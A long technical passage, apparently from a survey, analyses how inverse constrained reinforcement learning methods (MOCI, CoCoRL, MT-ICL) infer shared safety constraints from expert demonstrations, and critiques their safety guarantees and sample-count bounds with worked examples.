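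Fitting only the values makes the results worse in every task, and in two of them worse than ICSDICE's. A network can predict rewards accurately while getting their slopes wrong, and the KKT conditions depend on the slopes. The experiment therefore shows that the method can tolerate some errors in the reward, but not that it could work without being given the reward.

Even with the exact reward, the walker breaks its speed limit in about 7% of steps. CF-KKT learns a single constraint, as MT-ICL does, so it has no certified set to use instead. Each of the five robot tasks has its own constraint and only one reward function, so the results don't show how much CF-KKT would gain from pooling demonstrations of different tasks.

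## Can the rewards and the shared constraint be inferred together?

CoCoRL does not need the experts' rewards, but it permits only behavior that the demonstrations cover. Most methods that permit more need the rewards as input. A learner could instead try to infer both each expert's reward and the shared constraint from the demonstrations.

Rewards and constraints are hard to infer together because either can explain the same behaviour. If nobody walks through water, that may be because it is forbidden or because everybody dislikes getting wet. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) assumes a known reward and leaves to future work the need for a way to prefer some combinations of reward and constraint over others. Constraints also make the rewards harder to infer. When an expert is unconstrained and acts with some randomness, their behaviour determines the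 reward, apart from changes that don't affect which policy is best. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that this may no longer hold when there are safety constraints. A joint method therefore has to make further assumptions about what experts want and how they choose.

### How Multi-Objective Constraint Inference works

Shah and colleagues' Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI) learns from a mixed set of demonstrations by several kinds of expert, not labeled by kind. The learner knows the dynamics, the features and the number of kinds. It assumes that each kind's reward is a weighted sum of the features, with its own weights, and that the constraint is a set of states that no expert may enter. Chou and colleagues' 2020 method also solves for reward and constraint together, through optimality conditions, but it uses one set of reward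 weights for all experts.

Like the maximum-likelihood methods in the fourth section, MOCI assumes that experts take better paths more often and never take forbidden ones. The probability of a permitted path is

P(path) = Σ_k m_k exp(R_k(path)) / Z_k, summed over the kinds of expert k

m_k is the share of recordings from kind k, and R_k(path) is the total reward that kind k gets from the path. Z_k is the sum of exp(R_k) over all permitted paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

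The method starts with random reward weights and no forbidden states, then repeats three steps:

1. For each recording, it calculates the probability that each kind of expert made it.
2. It updates the shares m_k and the reward weights. If a kind's recordings contain more grass than the model predicts, for example, that kind's weight for grass goes up.
3. It considers every state that no recording visits and forbids the one whose removal makes the recordings most probable. It continues until the next removal would raise the average log-probability per recording by no more than a chosen threshold.

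This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when some of the data, here the labels, are missing. The third step only adds forbidden states, so if MOCI forbids a safe state while its reward estimates are still poor, that state stays forbidden.

### Why the likelihood favours false constraints

Suppose four paths lead to a goal: over grass, over rocks, through water and along a gravel track. The water is forbidden and the track is allowed. Ten grass-lovers walked over the grass, and ten rock-lovers walked over the rocks. Under MOCI's current estimates, exp(reward) is 17 for a walker's favourite path and 1 for each of the others, so Z is 20 for both kinds of walker.

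If MOCI forbids the track, Z falls to 19 for both kinds. Nothing else changes, because no recording uses the track. Each recording becomes 20/19 times as probable, and all 20 together become (20/19)^20, or about 2.8, times as probable. Forbidding the water has the same effect.

| Path | Recordings that use it | Rise in log-probability per recording if forbidden | Actually forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
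| Grass | 10 | Not a candidate | No |
| Rocks | 10 | Not a candidate | No |
| Track | 0 | 0.051 | No |
| Water | 0 | 0.051 | Yes |

No threshold gives MOCI the right answer. At 0.05 it forbids both the track and the water, and at 0.06 it forbids neither.

Shah and colleagues describe their method, MOCI, as forbidding a state only if this raises the likelihood for every kind of expert at once. Any unvisited state that all kinds of expert might have crossed meets this condition, so only the threshold stops MOCI from forbidding all such states.

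The evidence that the track is forbidden is weak. If only the water were closed, each walker would take the track with probability 1/19, so there is about a 34% chance that none of the 20 would use it. Someone who gave the track a 10% chance of being forbidden should raise that to only about 25%. Maximum likelihood leaves out this initial estimate. Scobee and Sastry derive it by treating all possible constraints as equally likely beforehand.

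Shah and colleagues average the rise over the recordings so that one threshold works for any number of them. But the average doesn't reflect how much evidence there is. Two walks that avoid the track are almost no evidence that it is closed, and 2,000 would be overwhelming evidence, yet the average rise is 0.051 in both cases. Extra recordings therefore reduce false constraints only because somebody may eventually use the track, which removes it from the list of candidates. The diverse tasks that Kim and colleagues recommend help in the same way. With only the grass-lovers' recordings, the rocks would also have been a candidate.

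### Results on small grids

In the 36-tile test from the first section, MOCI forbade some safe tiles, including an ordinary one at the top right. Both kinds of walker were going from the top left corner to the bottom right, and neither had visited that tile. MOCI did learn which terrain each kind preferred.

Shah and colleagues also ran MOCI on 50 freshly simulated sets of walks. On average, 13% of the tiles it marked as forbidden were safe, and it missed 4.5% of the forbidden tiles. The conditions favoured the method, because the simulated walkers chose their paths according to the model that MOCI assumes, and it was given the correct number of kinds of walker, two.

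On a grid of 25 tiles, the mean squared error of the learned constraint was 0.027 for MOCI, 0.25 for MLCI and 0.36 for ICRL. MLCI, a successor to Scobee and Sastry's method, and ICRL, which represents the constraint with a neural network, both assume a single known reward. If every tile counts as either 0 or 1, an error of 0.027 means that less than one tile is wrong on average, and 0.25 means about six. MOCI took more than twice as long as MLCI but was about 13 times as fast as ICRL. The comparison did not include CoCoRL or MT-ICL, which were designed for experts with different goals.

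Separating the two kinds of walker seems to contribute little to this advantage. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues ran MOCI on the same mixed recordings but let it fit only one reward to everybody:

| Average over 50 runs | One reward for everybody | Two kinds of expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the constraint | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Marked tiles that really are forbidden | 85.7% | 86.9% |
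| Forbidden tiles found | 93.5% | 95.5% |

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs. This makes sense because both versions select from the same list of unvisited tiles, and pooling the recordings shortens that list whether or not the method is given labels for who made them. Identifying the kinds of demonstrator could matter more where their preferences are harder to average, but this experiment doesn't test that.

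The number of false constraints also depends on the threshold. Of the four values tested, from 0.01 to 2, the highest consistently gave the fewest false constraints, but a high threshold makes the method more likely to miss real ones. Choosing a good value requires some idea of how much of the unvisited area is safe, which the recordings don't provide.

### Telling a dislike from a prohibition

The grid test cannot show whether MOCI distinguishes a shared constraint from a shared dislike, because water was both impassable to the simulated walkers and negatively weighted in their true rewards. A strong enough dislike of water would have explained the same walks without any constraint. Once MOCI has forbidden every water tile, it can't use the recordings to correct its estimate of water's weight, because neither the recordings nor the model's predictions contain any water.

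If the walkers only disliked water, a learner that forbids it may block a useful route in a new task. The agent could also enter water that is forbidden if the learner treats it as a dislike and the reward on the other side is large enough, as with the shared penalties in the second section.

Scobee and Sastry avoided this problem in an experiment with 16 volunteers. They first inferred a reward from recordings of people crossing an empty space, then placed an obstacle in it and used new recordings to infer the constraint. The method detected the obstacle but also marked three tiles outside it. This design requires recordings of the same task with and without the constraint, which would be hard to get for most safety rules and unethical to collect for some, such as the rule that drivers must not hit pedestrians.

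### Earlier joint methods

Earlier methods also infer rewards and constraints together, but they don't pool several tasks to find one common constraint. Liu and colleagues describe a Bayesian method by Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019) that divides each recording into segments and infers a separate goal and constraint for each one. These constraints apply to stages of a task rather than across tasks.

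*Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems* (Liu and Zhu) considers several experts cooperating in one environment, with the recordings spread over several learners that cannot share them. Each expert has its own reward, but they all act at the same time and pursue the sum of these rewards, so this is one joint task. As is usual for gradient methods, the learners' estimates of the constraint converge to a point where small changes no longer help much, which need not be the true constraint. *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* (Liu and Zhu, 2023) extends the approach to recordings that arrive one after another.

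*Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) does use many tasks, but each has its own reward, cost function and threshold. The tasks share a starting point from which the learner can quickly adapt to a new one. In an experiment with a real drone, the goal and the obstacles moved from task to task. After training on 50 tasks, the learner saw one demonstration of each new task. It reached the goal safely 96% of the time, compared with 62% for a learner without the earlier training, and hit obstacles 2% of the time instead of 16%. For linear rewards and costs, Liu and Zhu bound the expected difference between the learned policy's cost and the expert's. The bound gets looser as the new expert's behaviour moves away from that of the training experts. Their method needs a demonstration of the new task, which CoCoRL, MT-ICL and MOCI do not.

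In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park learn a constraint from one task and reuse it on others. One of their tasks is to carry an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15 degrees. The learner first infers an overall reward from the demonstrations. It then looks for the task reward that explains as much of the behaviour as possible using only hand-chosen features, such as the positions of the tray and the goal. The rest of the overall reward becomes the constraint, and the limit is the highest cost at any step of the demonstrations.

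After 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, this method succeeded in up to 89.1% of simulated runs, and its success rate with new objects was up to 72% higher than that of the next best method. However, the choice of features largely determines the split between reward and constraint, and any preference the features leave out can end up in the constraint. The later *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) takes the task reward as given and learns rules about order and timing, such as waiting until a traffic light turns green.

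### Gains and losses compared with the convex hull

MOCI labels every state as either allowed or forbidden. On a new task, an agent can therefore combine visited states in ways that no expert did, and can also cross unvisited states that MOCI labels as allowed. CoCoRL with full occupancy measures generally permits neither.

But MOCI has no proof of safety. The additional freedom it allows outside the hull depends on its assumptions about rewards, choices and the form of the constraint. Scobee and Sastry prove a guarantee for adding constraints greedily, but it concerns how well the constraints explain the demonstrations, not whether the remaining paths are safe. The paths ruled out by the greedily chosen constraints always have at least 63% as much probability under the original model as those ruled out by the best set of the same size.

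The unvisited states that MOCI leaves open are often the ones it has the least evidence about. If experts had little reason to enter a state, forbidding it barely changes the likelihood of the demonstrations, so the change stays below the threshold. In a simulation by Scobee and Sastry, agents travelled from the bottom left of a grid to the bottom right, and moving diagonally up and left was forbidden. The method missed this rule because the agents would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. An agent that relied on the inferred constraints to reach a goal in the opposite direction could break the rule at its first step.

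MOCI also can't represent limits on how often an agent does something. In the three-action example, the experts together use all three actions, so even a version of MOCI that could forbid actions would forbid none of them. It would infer that the first expert likes *a* and *b* equally. On the new task with reward (1, 0.2, 0), the agent would always choose *a* and break the rule. CoCoRL finds the best safe policy from the same three demonstrations.

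## In what sense is the inferred set safe on a new task?

CoCoRL and MT-ICL both have theorems about safety on new tasks, but their guarantees differ. CoCoRL's holds for each new reward function individually, because its proof doesn't use a reward. It doesn't require the experts to be optimal or the new task to resemble theirs.

MT-ICL's guarantee, Theorem 3.5 of Kim and colleagues, holds on average over new tasks drawn at random from the same distribution as the demonstrated tasks. If someone recorded only drivers who turn left or right, the guarantee does not cover driving straight across the crossroads.

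### What the average guarantee allows

Suppose the learner has seen K tasks and played the game for N rounds. On a new task with reward r, it uses constrained reinforcement learning with a learned cost function and a limit of zero, which gives a policy π. Let π_E be the policy an expert would use on the same task. According to the theorem, if K is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the N learned cost functions satisfies

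average of [J_{c\*}(π) − J_{c\*}(π_E)] ≤ ε̄T + 3εT

average of [G_r(π) − G_r(π_E)] ≥ −2εT

Both averages are over the distribution of tasks, T is the number of steps, and c\* is the true cost. The excess cost has three parts:

- ε̄T is the constraint player's regret, as in the single-task theorem. More rounds reduce it.
- εT comes from estimating an average over all tasks from only K of them.
- 2εT comes from tasks whose experts break the learned constraint. A candidate that permits all K observed experts may still forbid up to a share ε of the others, and on those tasks two policies' costs can differ by as much as 2T.

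The last kind of task also explains the possible loss of reward, since a learner that is not allowed to copy the expert can earn up to 2T less.

Because the bound applies to the average cost over tasks, a learner can satisfy it and still violate the constraint severely on a few tasks. With 1,000 steps, ε = 0.01 and no regret, the permitted excess is 30. Suppose each violation costs 1 and the experts' cost is zero. A learner that matches the experts on 97% of tasks and violates the constraint at every step on the other 3% would stay within the bound. A learner that is more cautious than the experts on the ordinary tasks could fail on even more tasks, because its lower cost on the ordinary ones offsets the violations.

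In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) distinguish between meeting constraints on average over tasks and meeting them on every task. Their tasks can differ in costs and dynamics as well as rewards, and the learner observes the costs. To get safety on every task, they assume a single policy satisfies every task's constraints with some margin. When the tasks share their dynamics and constraints, every demonstrated policy is already safe on all of them, though perhaps without a margin.

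### Two problems with the safety proof

Theorem 3.5 relies on Assumption 3.4, which requires that the experts' true cost be at most zero on average over tasks and that every candidate in C allow at least one policy. The first requirement lets some experts break the true constraint if others stay well below the limit. But the algorithm discards any candidate that even one observed expert breaks, so a single observed violation is enough to eliminate the true constraint.

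In the three-action example, the hidden rule assigns a cost of 1 to a and −1 to b and c. Suppose the first expert plays (0.6, 0.4, 0) instead of (0.5, 0.5, 0). Its cost is then 0.2, and the other two experts' costs are 0 and −1, so the average is below zero and the assumption holds. The algorithm still discards the true cost function. The constraint player's best remaining cost function assigns 2/3 to a and −1 to b and c, which allows a to be played up to 60% of the time.

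The proof measures the constraint player's regret against every candidate in C, including the discarded ones, so this regret need not shrink to zero. Assuming that every expert is safe on its own task would solve the problem.

The second problem remains even if every expert is safe. According to the proof, a learner's cost under the current cost function is never higher than the expert's, because both meet the limit of zero. But the expert's cost may be well below zero while the learner's is exactly zero.

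An example with one task and one decision shows that this can make the theorem false. Action a earns 1 and b earns 0. The true cost is 0.9 for a and 0 for b, so the rule forbids a and the expert plays b. Suppose C also contains a wrong cost function, which assigns 0 to a and −1 to b. Under the wrong function, a is exactly at the limit, so the learner plays it. The learner's cost then exceeds the expert's by 1 under the wrong function and by 0.9 under the true one. The constraint player picks the function with the larger difference, so it can keep the wrong one forever without any regret. Every draw from the distribution gives the same task, so there is no sampling error. The bound is therefore as close to zero as we like, but the learner's true excess cost is 0.9.

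The bound becomes correct if we add the experts' average *slack*, which is how far they stay below the limit under the learned cost function. In this example the slack is 1, which is more than the excess of 0.9. The learner can estimate the slack from the demonstrations, but it is often large even when the learned constraint is right. In the original three-action example, a learner using the true rule would be perfectly safe, but the expert who always plays b has a slack of 1 under that rule, so the average is 1/3. The corrected bound is tight only if the constraint binds on most tasks.

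The single-task theorem doesn't have this problem, because its limit is the expert's own cost. The reward half of Theorem 3.5 is also unaffected, because its proof doesn't use this step.

| | Convex hull (Theorem 1) | Multi-task game (Theorem 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks covered | Every reward function | The average task from the training distribution |
| Requirement on the experts | Each is safe | Safe on average as stated, but the proof needs each to be safe |
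| Excess cost allowed | None | (ε̄ + 3ε)T, plus the experts' average slack |
| Reward promised | At least that of the best demonstrated policy | On average, at most 2εT below an expert on the new task |
| Prior knowledge | Features that determine every cost | A class that contains the true cost function |

The game could earn more reward than the hull, because an expert on the new task may do far better than any of the earlier experts would, but the hull has the stronger safety guarantee.

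### Why a single run can still break the limit

Both theorems limit a policy's average cost over many runs, not its cost in each run. Suppose drivers may follow too closely for one second per trip on average. A policy that follows too closely for 100 seconds on one trip in every 100, and never on the others, meets this limit exactly. If costs can't be negative, the limit also restricts how often high costs occur, since at most one trip in ten can have a cost of ten times the limit or more.

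The δ in Theorem 3.5 is the chance that the sample of tasks was misleading, so 1 − δ is also not the probability that a single run is safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this distinction for its own safety theorem, where the stated probability is over the randomness of learning.

A total can also hide how bad the worst moment was, which is the concern of *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Driving 1 km/h over the speed limit for 50 seconds adds up to the same total as driving 50 km/h over it for one second. Discounting also hides late violations. With γ = 0.9, a collision at step 50 counts about 0.5% as much as one at the start.

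Some limits on total cost do control the chance that a run includes an unsafe step. For runs of T + 1 steps, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − p/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −p/(T + 1) to each safe one. If the expected total cost, without discounting, is at most zero, then the expected number of unsafe steps is at most p, and so the chance of any unsafe step is also at most p.

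But a learner that infers the limit from demonstrations can't choose p, because it inherits whatever limit the experts obeyed. If the experts were allowed to be in an unsafe state 5% of the time, a run of 100 steps may contain five unsafe steps on average, and every run could include at least one.

The hull does preserve rules that the experts never break. If a feature counts collisions and every demonstrated policy has an expected total of exactly zero, every policy in the hull also has an expected total of zero. Because the count can't be negative, such a policy crashes with probability zero. But it is hard to know that the experts' totals are exactly zero, because a driver who crashes on 3% of trips has about a 5% chance of completing 100 recorded trips without a crash.

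Another approach is to monitor the agent while it acts. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the remaining budget and time into a limit on the cost of the next action. The method assumes that costs are never negative, but CoCoRL's facets can produce negative costs. The constraints that Zhang and colleagues learn must hold at every step with probability one, so a low average cost can't make up for a violation.

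### How many recorded runs the hull needs

With a limited number of recorded runs, the learner can only estimate the demonstrators' feature expectations. If chance makes a demonstrator's cost look higher than it is, the estimated hull extends too far and may include unsafe policies.

Lindner and colleagues address this in Theorem 5. They allow the cost to exceed the limit by ε and ask how many runs of each policy keep the chance of a larger excess below δ. With n constraints, k demonstrated policies and d features, their answer is

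runs per policy > d log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ))

This formula appears to be missing a square. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the discounted total of a run is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of N independent values, all within a range of width R, is too high by at least ε with probability at most exp(−2Nε²/R²). There are nk averages that could be too high, so each must have a failure probability of at most δ/(nk). Setting R = 1/(1 − γ) gives

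runs per policy ≥ log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

Lindner and colleagues use McDiarmid's inequality, which gives the same result for an average, but they don't square the range. Their range, d/(1 − γ), is also wider than necessary, which partly compensates for the missing square. The table compares the two formulas for three constraints, 50 demonstrated policies, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1.

| Discount factor γ | Features d | Runs per policy, published formula | Runs per policy, Hoeffding |
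|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 200,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The published number is too low whenever d is smaller than 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, suppose that every run has a cost of either 0 or the maximum of 10, with equal probability, and that the limit is 5. After 20,000 runs of each policy, there is about an 11% chance that at least one of the 50 averages is too high by more than 0.1. Under the theorem, this chance should be below 5%. With 40,000 runs, it is well under 1%.

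Even the smaller number is impractical for human demonstrations. Forty thousand runs of each of 50 policies is two million recordings, and each driver would have to follow a single policy throughout. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, so fewer runs are enough if a policy's cost varies little. Doubling the allowed excess ε also cuts the number of runs by three quarters.

Theorem 5 covers only errors in the demonstrations. The learner also has to estimate the feature expectations of its own new policy, usually in a simulator. It can run the simulator any number of times, but if the simulator is inaccurate, a policy that appears to be in the hull may be outside it.

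### The guaranteed hull

If no excess is acceptable, the learner can use a smaller set. Lindner and colleagues suggest surrounding each estimate with a region that very probably contains the true feature expectations. The *guaranteed hull* is the set of points that are in the convex hull of the true values wherever those values lie in their regions. If all the regions contain the true values, every point in this set is safe.

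Suppose there is one feature, and two demonstrators have estimated totals of 2 and 6. If each estimate could be off by 0.5, the guaranteed hull is the interval from 2.5 to 5.5. If each could be off by 2.5, the first total might be as high as 4.5 and the second as low as 3.5. No point is then certain to lie between the two totals, so the guaranteed hull is empty.

With more features, the guaranteed hull can be empty even if the errors are tiny. Two demonstrations with two features form a line segment, and shifting both endpoints slightly to one side gives a segment that doesn't touch the first. If each region has some width in every direction, the guaranteed hull is empty unless the learner has at least d + 1 demonstrations, where d is the number of features. Computing the hull is fast with two or three features but soon becomes slow with more. Even if the hull is empty, the learner can safely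 copy one of the demonstrators, whatever that demonstrator's feature expectations are.

The estimation problem goes away if every recorded run, not just each policy's average, stays within the limits. The learner can then treat each run's totals as a point and take the hull of those points, and the original proof applies exactly. Lindner and colleagues mention this stronger assumption for cases with only one recording of each policy. It is plausible for a rule against hitting pedestrians, but not for a soft limit that drivers sometimes exceed.

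### An unsafe demonstration

An unsafe demonstration does limited damage to the hull. If one demonstrator exceeds a limit by e and the rest are safe, a policy that gives this demonstrator a weight of α exceeds it by at most αe, so no policy in the hull is worse than the worst demonstrator. But the learner may well choose α = 1, because breaking the rule often earns more reward. With the careless expert from the three-action example, the hull allows action a 60% of the time, just as the game does.

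The game has no such cap in general. Once the algorithm discards the true constraint, the result depends on the other candidates in C, and the strictest one left might be much too lenient. Neither method can detect the unsafe demonstration from the recordings, because both assume that the experts are safe. Lindner and colleagues list this assumption among CoCoRL's main limitations, along with the need for someone to supply the features.

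### A cost that depends on a missing feature

A slightly incomplete list of features weakens the safety guarantee only slightly. If the true cost at every step is within η of some weighted sum of the features, then using that sum changes a policy's total cost by at most η/(1 − γ). The sum can overstate the demonstrators' total costs and understate the new policy's, so a policy in the hull exceeds the limit by at most 2η/(1 − γ). With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.2 out of a maximum total of 10.

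If the list leaves out something important, η is large and the bound is useless. This may not be apparent from the recordings, because the missing feature may matter only on the new task. For example, the pedestrian crossing from the first section might be on the far side of the junction, which drivers who turn never reach. Their recordings would then contain no information about how to behave there. MT-ICL has the same weakness if no cost function in C depends on pedestrians.

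### No policy in the hull

If the dynamics haven't changed, the hull contains the demonstrated policies, so the new task has a solution in principle. The learner may still fail to find one. In the driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues search for a policy with the cross-entropy method, which samples random policies and then samples more near the better ones. When the hull is small, this search sometimes finds no policy that meets all the constraints.

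The car then uses a default controller that stops before the junction and waits. This is safe but earns no reward. Someone must also know a safe controller in advance, since the demonstrations don't provide one. Waiting is a reasonable default at a junction but would be dangerous in the middle of a motorway.

### A new environment

Suppose the experts drove on dry roads and the learner has to drive on ice. As with the worse brakes in the third section, the hull's limits remain valid if the costs and thresholds haven't changed. But the experts' policies may no longer be safe, because the same actions have different results on ice.

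For example, suppose a car may be off the road for at most 5% of the time, and the recorded drivers were off it between 0% and 4% of the time. If the learner copies the fastest driver on ice, the car might slide and spend 12% of the time off the road. If the learner instead looks for a policy that stays between 0% and 4% *on ice*, the car has to slow down, and the policy meets the true limit. The learner therefore needs a simulator of the icy road, because checking the policy in the old simulator would give no protection on ice.

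The hull's spurious limits can make the new problem impossible. Suppose average speed is another feature, and all the recorded drivers averaged between 50 and 70 km/h. If a car has to drive at 40 km/h to stay on an icy road, no policy can keep it both on the road and within the hull, even though driving slowly is safe. This becomes more likely as the features get more detailed. If the features are full occupancy measures, the hull may contain none that a policy can achieve under the new dynamics.

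Liu and colleagues point out that a forbidden state stays forbidden under new dynamics, but this helps only if the learner has identified the right states. Qadri and colleagues found that the set inferred through the game may also include states that are dangerous only for the demonstrator's own vehicle.

The rule may also depend on the conditions. Drivers who leave a gap of two seconds on a dry road would leave a longer one on ice. A learner that correctly inferred the two-second gap from driving on dry roads could keep to it on ice and still drive too close.

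## How many distinct tasks are needed?

The number of tasks a learner needs depends on its goal. Lindner and colleagues count the tasks needed for the learner to lose no reward on a new task. Kim and colleagues count the tasks needed to recover the constraint exactly, and the tasks needed to behave well on average over new tasks. These counts range from one or two to many thousands, and several of the published ones turn out to be wrong when checked.

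### No regret on a new task

Suppose tasks arrive at random and every reward is a weighted sum of the features. Then the best safe policy for a task lies at a corner of the true safe set, and an optimal expert demonstrates that policy. If a later task has the same best corner, its best policy is already in CoCoRL's hull, so the learner has no regret on that task.

Let N be the number of corners and p_v the probability that corner v is the best one for a random task. All k demonstrations miss that corner with probability (1 − p_v)^k. The chance that a new task needs a corner that nobody has demonstrated is therefore

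p_1(1 − p_1)^k + p_2(1 − p_2)^k + … + p_N(1 − p_N)^k

Theorem 3 of Lindner and colleagues keeps this sum below a chosen δ by keeping each of its N terms below δ/N. A corner with p_v at or below δ/N meets that condition already. For the others, they drop the factor p_v and replace (1 − p_v)^k with the larger (1 − δ/N)^k. This gives

k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − δ/N)

In the three-action example, the true safe set has four corners. With δ = 0.1, the theorem requires 146 tasks.

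That is about ten times too many. The proof treats a corner as very rare when it works out how often the demonstrations miss it, but as certain when it works out how often a new task needs it, and no corner can be both. *The Missing Mass Problem* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2011) studies the same sum for any kind of random sampling, such as catching fish of different species from a pond. It shows that p(1 − p)^k is largest at p = 1/(k + 1), where it is less than 1/(ek), with e ≈ 2.718. The sum is therefore less than N/(ek), so N/(eδ) tasks are enough, which is 15 for the three-action example.

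Once k is somewhat larger than N, the sum is highest when one corner is common and all the others are equally rare. Calculating the requirement for this worst case with four corners gives exactly 11 tasks.

The table compares these counts with those for a larger safe set, in which each of ten features can independently take any value from 0 to 1. This set is a ten-dimensional cube with 1,024 corners.

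| Tasks needed for at most a 10% chance of regret | Three-action example | Ten-dimensional cube |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 3 | 146 | 94,553 |
| Bound from Berend and Kontorovich | 15 | 3,768 |
| Worst distribution of tasks, calculated exactly | 11 | 3,763 |
| All corners equally likely | 9 | 2,357 |

If the learner has to estimate the experts' feature expectations from recordings, Theorem 6 of Lindner and colleagues splits the allowed failure probability δ between missing a corner and estimating it badly. That raises the theorem's count for the three-action example from 146 to 349, and the tighter bound from 15 to 30.

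### What the 10% means

The 10% is an average over both the demonstrations and the new task, so the risk for a particular learner depends on which demonstrations it received. With four equally likely corners and nine demonstrations, the chance that a new task needs a corner missing from the demonstrations is about 7.5% on average. But 29% of learners will have missed at least one corner, and for them, at least a quarter of new tasks will need a missing corner.

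*Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) considers the stronger requirement that the missing share be small with high probability. For four corners, a union bound gives a rough answer. The demonstrations could miss any of 14 sets of corners, excluding the empty set and the full set, since they cannot miss every corner. If more than 10% of tasks need a corner in a given set, the probability that k demonstrations all miss that set is below 0.9^k. Since 14 × 0.9^54 is just under 0.05, 54 tasks give at least a 95% probability that no more than 10% of new tasks need a missing corner.

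A learner can also estimate the missing share from its own demonstrations, without knowing how many corners there are. The Good-Turing estimate, which Berend and Kontorovich describe, is the number of corners demonstrated exactly once, divided by the number of demonstrations. The three experts in the original example each demonstrated a different corner, so the estimate is 3/3, or 100%, and the learner has no evidence yet that it has seen most of what new tasks will need. If only two corners appeared exactly once in 40 demonstrations, the estimate would fall to 5%. To use the estimate, the learner must recognise when two experts are at the same corner. With noisy recordings, every expert looks slightly different, so the estimate stays at 100%.

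### Two conditions on the result

The argument so far assumes that each task has a single best policy. With reward (1, 1, 0), however, any policy that never chooses c and chooses a at most half the time is equally good, so the expert may choose (0.3, 0.7, 0), which is not a corner. Lindner and colleagues suggest in a footnote avoiding this problem by assuming a little noise in the rewards. The argument also works with ties if we count edges, and the whole set, as possible outcomes alongside the corners, because a policy such as (0.3, 0.7, 0) is also optimal for any later task with a tie along the same edge. The three-action example then has nine outcomes instead of four, and the bound gives 34 tasks.

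The assumption that rewards are linear in the features matters more. Under this assumption, copying the best demonstrated policy works as well as CoCoRL, as the third section explained, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that they could prove a similar guarantee for a learner that does this. Theorem 3 therefore covers the situation in which building the hull brings no benefit on a new task.

The theorem does not apply to driving straight across the junction, because the reward for that is not a weighted sum of the four safety features. For that task, the totals of a good policy need to fall inside the hull. With four features, five well-placed demonstrations are enough for any one safe policy, because every point in a four-dimensional solid is a weighted average of at most five of its corners. Randomly chosen drivers are less likely to be so well placed, and the simulation took around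 200 demonstrations to reach high returns.

### How many corners are there?

Lindner and colleagues put the number of corners at around n^⌊d/2⌋, where n is the number of constraints, d is the number of features and ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. With one constraint, this is 1 for any number of features, but the three-action example has one constraint and four corners.

The formula leaves out the sides of the set of achievable policies. The triangle of all policies already has three sides, because no action can have a negative probability. The safety rule adds a fourth, and a flat shape with four sides has four corners. A correct count would replace n with the total number of sides, including those unrelated to safety.

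In a finite world with full occupancy measures as features, the achievable set can have a corner for every deterministic policy, which means up to |A|^|S| corners for |S| states and |A| actions. Lindner and colleagues use grids with 100 cells and five actions, so the set could have up to 5^100 corners (about 8 × 10^69) before adding any safety constraints. A worst-case count based on corners is therefore too large to be useful in practice.

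The count can omit most of those corners, because they are not the best policy for any task the learner will be given. If a delivery robot has 20 possible destinations and one best route to each, N is at most 20, however large the city is. The bound then gives 74 tasks for a 10% chance of regret. Tasks are distinct here if they have different best policies, so a hundred recordings of trips to the same address count as one task.

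Prior knowledge about the costs can reduce the number much further. If the learner knows that raising a feature never lowers a cost, one demonstration at the corner where all ten features equal 1 is enough to certify the entire ten-dimensional cube as safe. The ordinary hull may need thousands of demonstrations to cover the same cube.

### Small regret is easier than no regret

Theorem 3 bounds the chance of any regret, however small, which can be much too strict. Suppose there are two features and the true safe set is a disc of radius 1. Each reward direction has its own best point on the edge, so the chance that an earlier expert has demonstrated exactly the right one is zero. Berend and Kontorovich prove that with infinitely many possible outcomes, the missing share can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

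The regret still shrinks quickly, because a nearby point on the edge is almost as good. If the rewards point in uniformly random directions and have length 1, the average regret after k tasks is at most π²/((k + 1)(k + 2)). After 20 tasks, this bound is about 0.02, compared with a best return of 1.

Once there are many tasks, halving the average regret takes about 1.4 times as many tasks in two dimensions and about 23 times as many in ten, because there are many more directions to cover in higher dimensions.

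This probably explains a result that the number of corners does not. In one-state problems with randomly chosen constraints, Lindner and colleagues found that CoCoRL needed more demonstrations as the number of features grew. Adding constraints made no noticeable difference, even though it creates more corners. All their constraints are tangent to a ball of radius 1, so adding more of them makes the safe set rounder. The new corners are close together, so missing one makes little difference.

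### Experts who are only roughly optimal

Theorem 4 covers experts who do not always choose the best safe policy. It assumes that they choose safe policies at random, with a density proportional to exp(β × return). The number β measures how much they care about the reward. At β = 0, they ignore it and every safe policy is equally likely. The theorem limits the chance of regret to δ once

k ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − exp(−βd/(1 − γ)))

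At β = 0, the exponential equals 1, so the denominator is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, and the required number of demonstrations is zero. But with no demonstrations, the hull is empty and the learner has no policy to choose from.

As β increases, the formula errs in the opposite direction and requires far too many demonstrations. For the three-action example, with δ = 0.1, three features and a single decision, it requires 73 demonstrations at β = 1 and about 39 trillion at β = 10. A higher β means better experts, which should make the learner's job easier, and Theorem 3 requires only 146 demonstrations when the experts are perfect.

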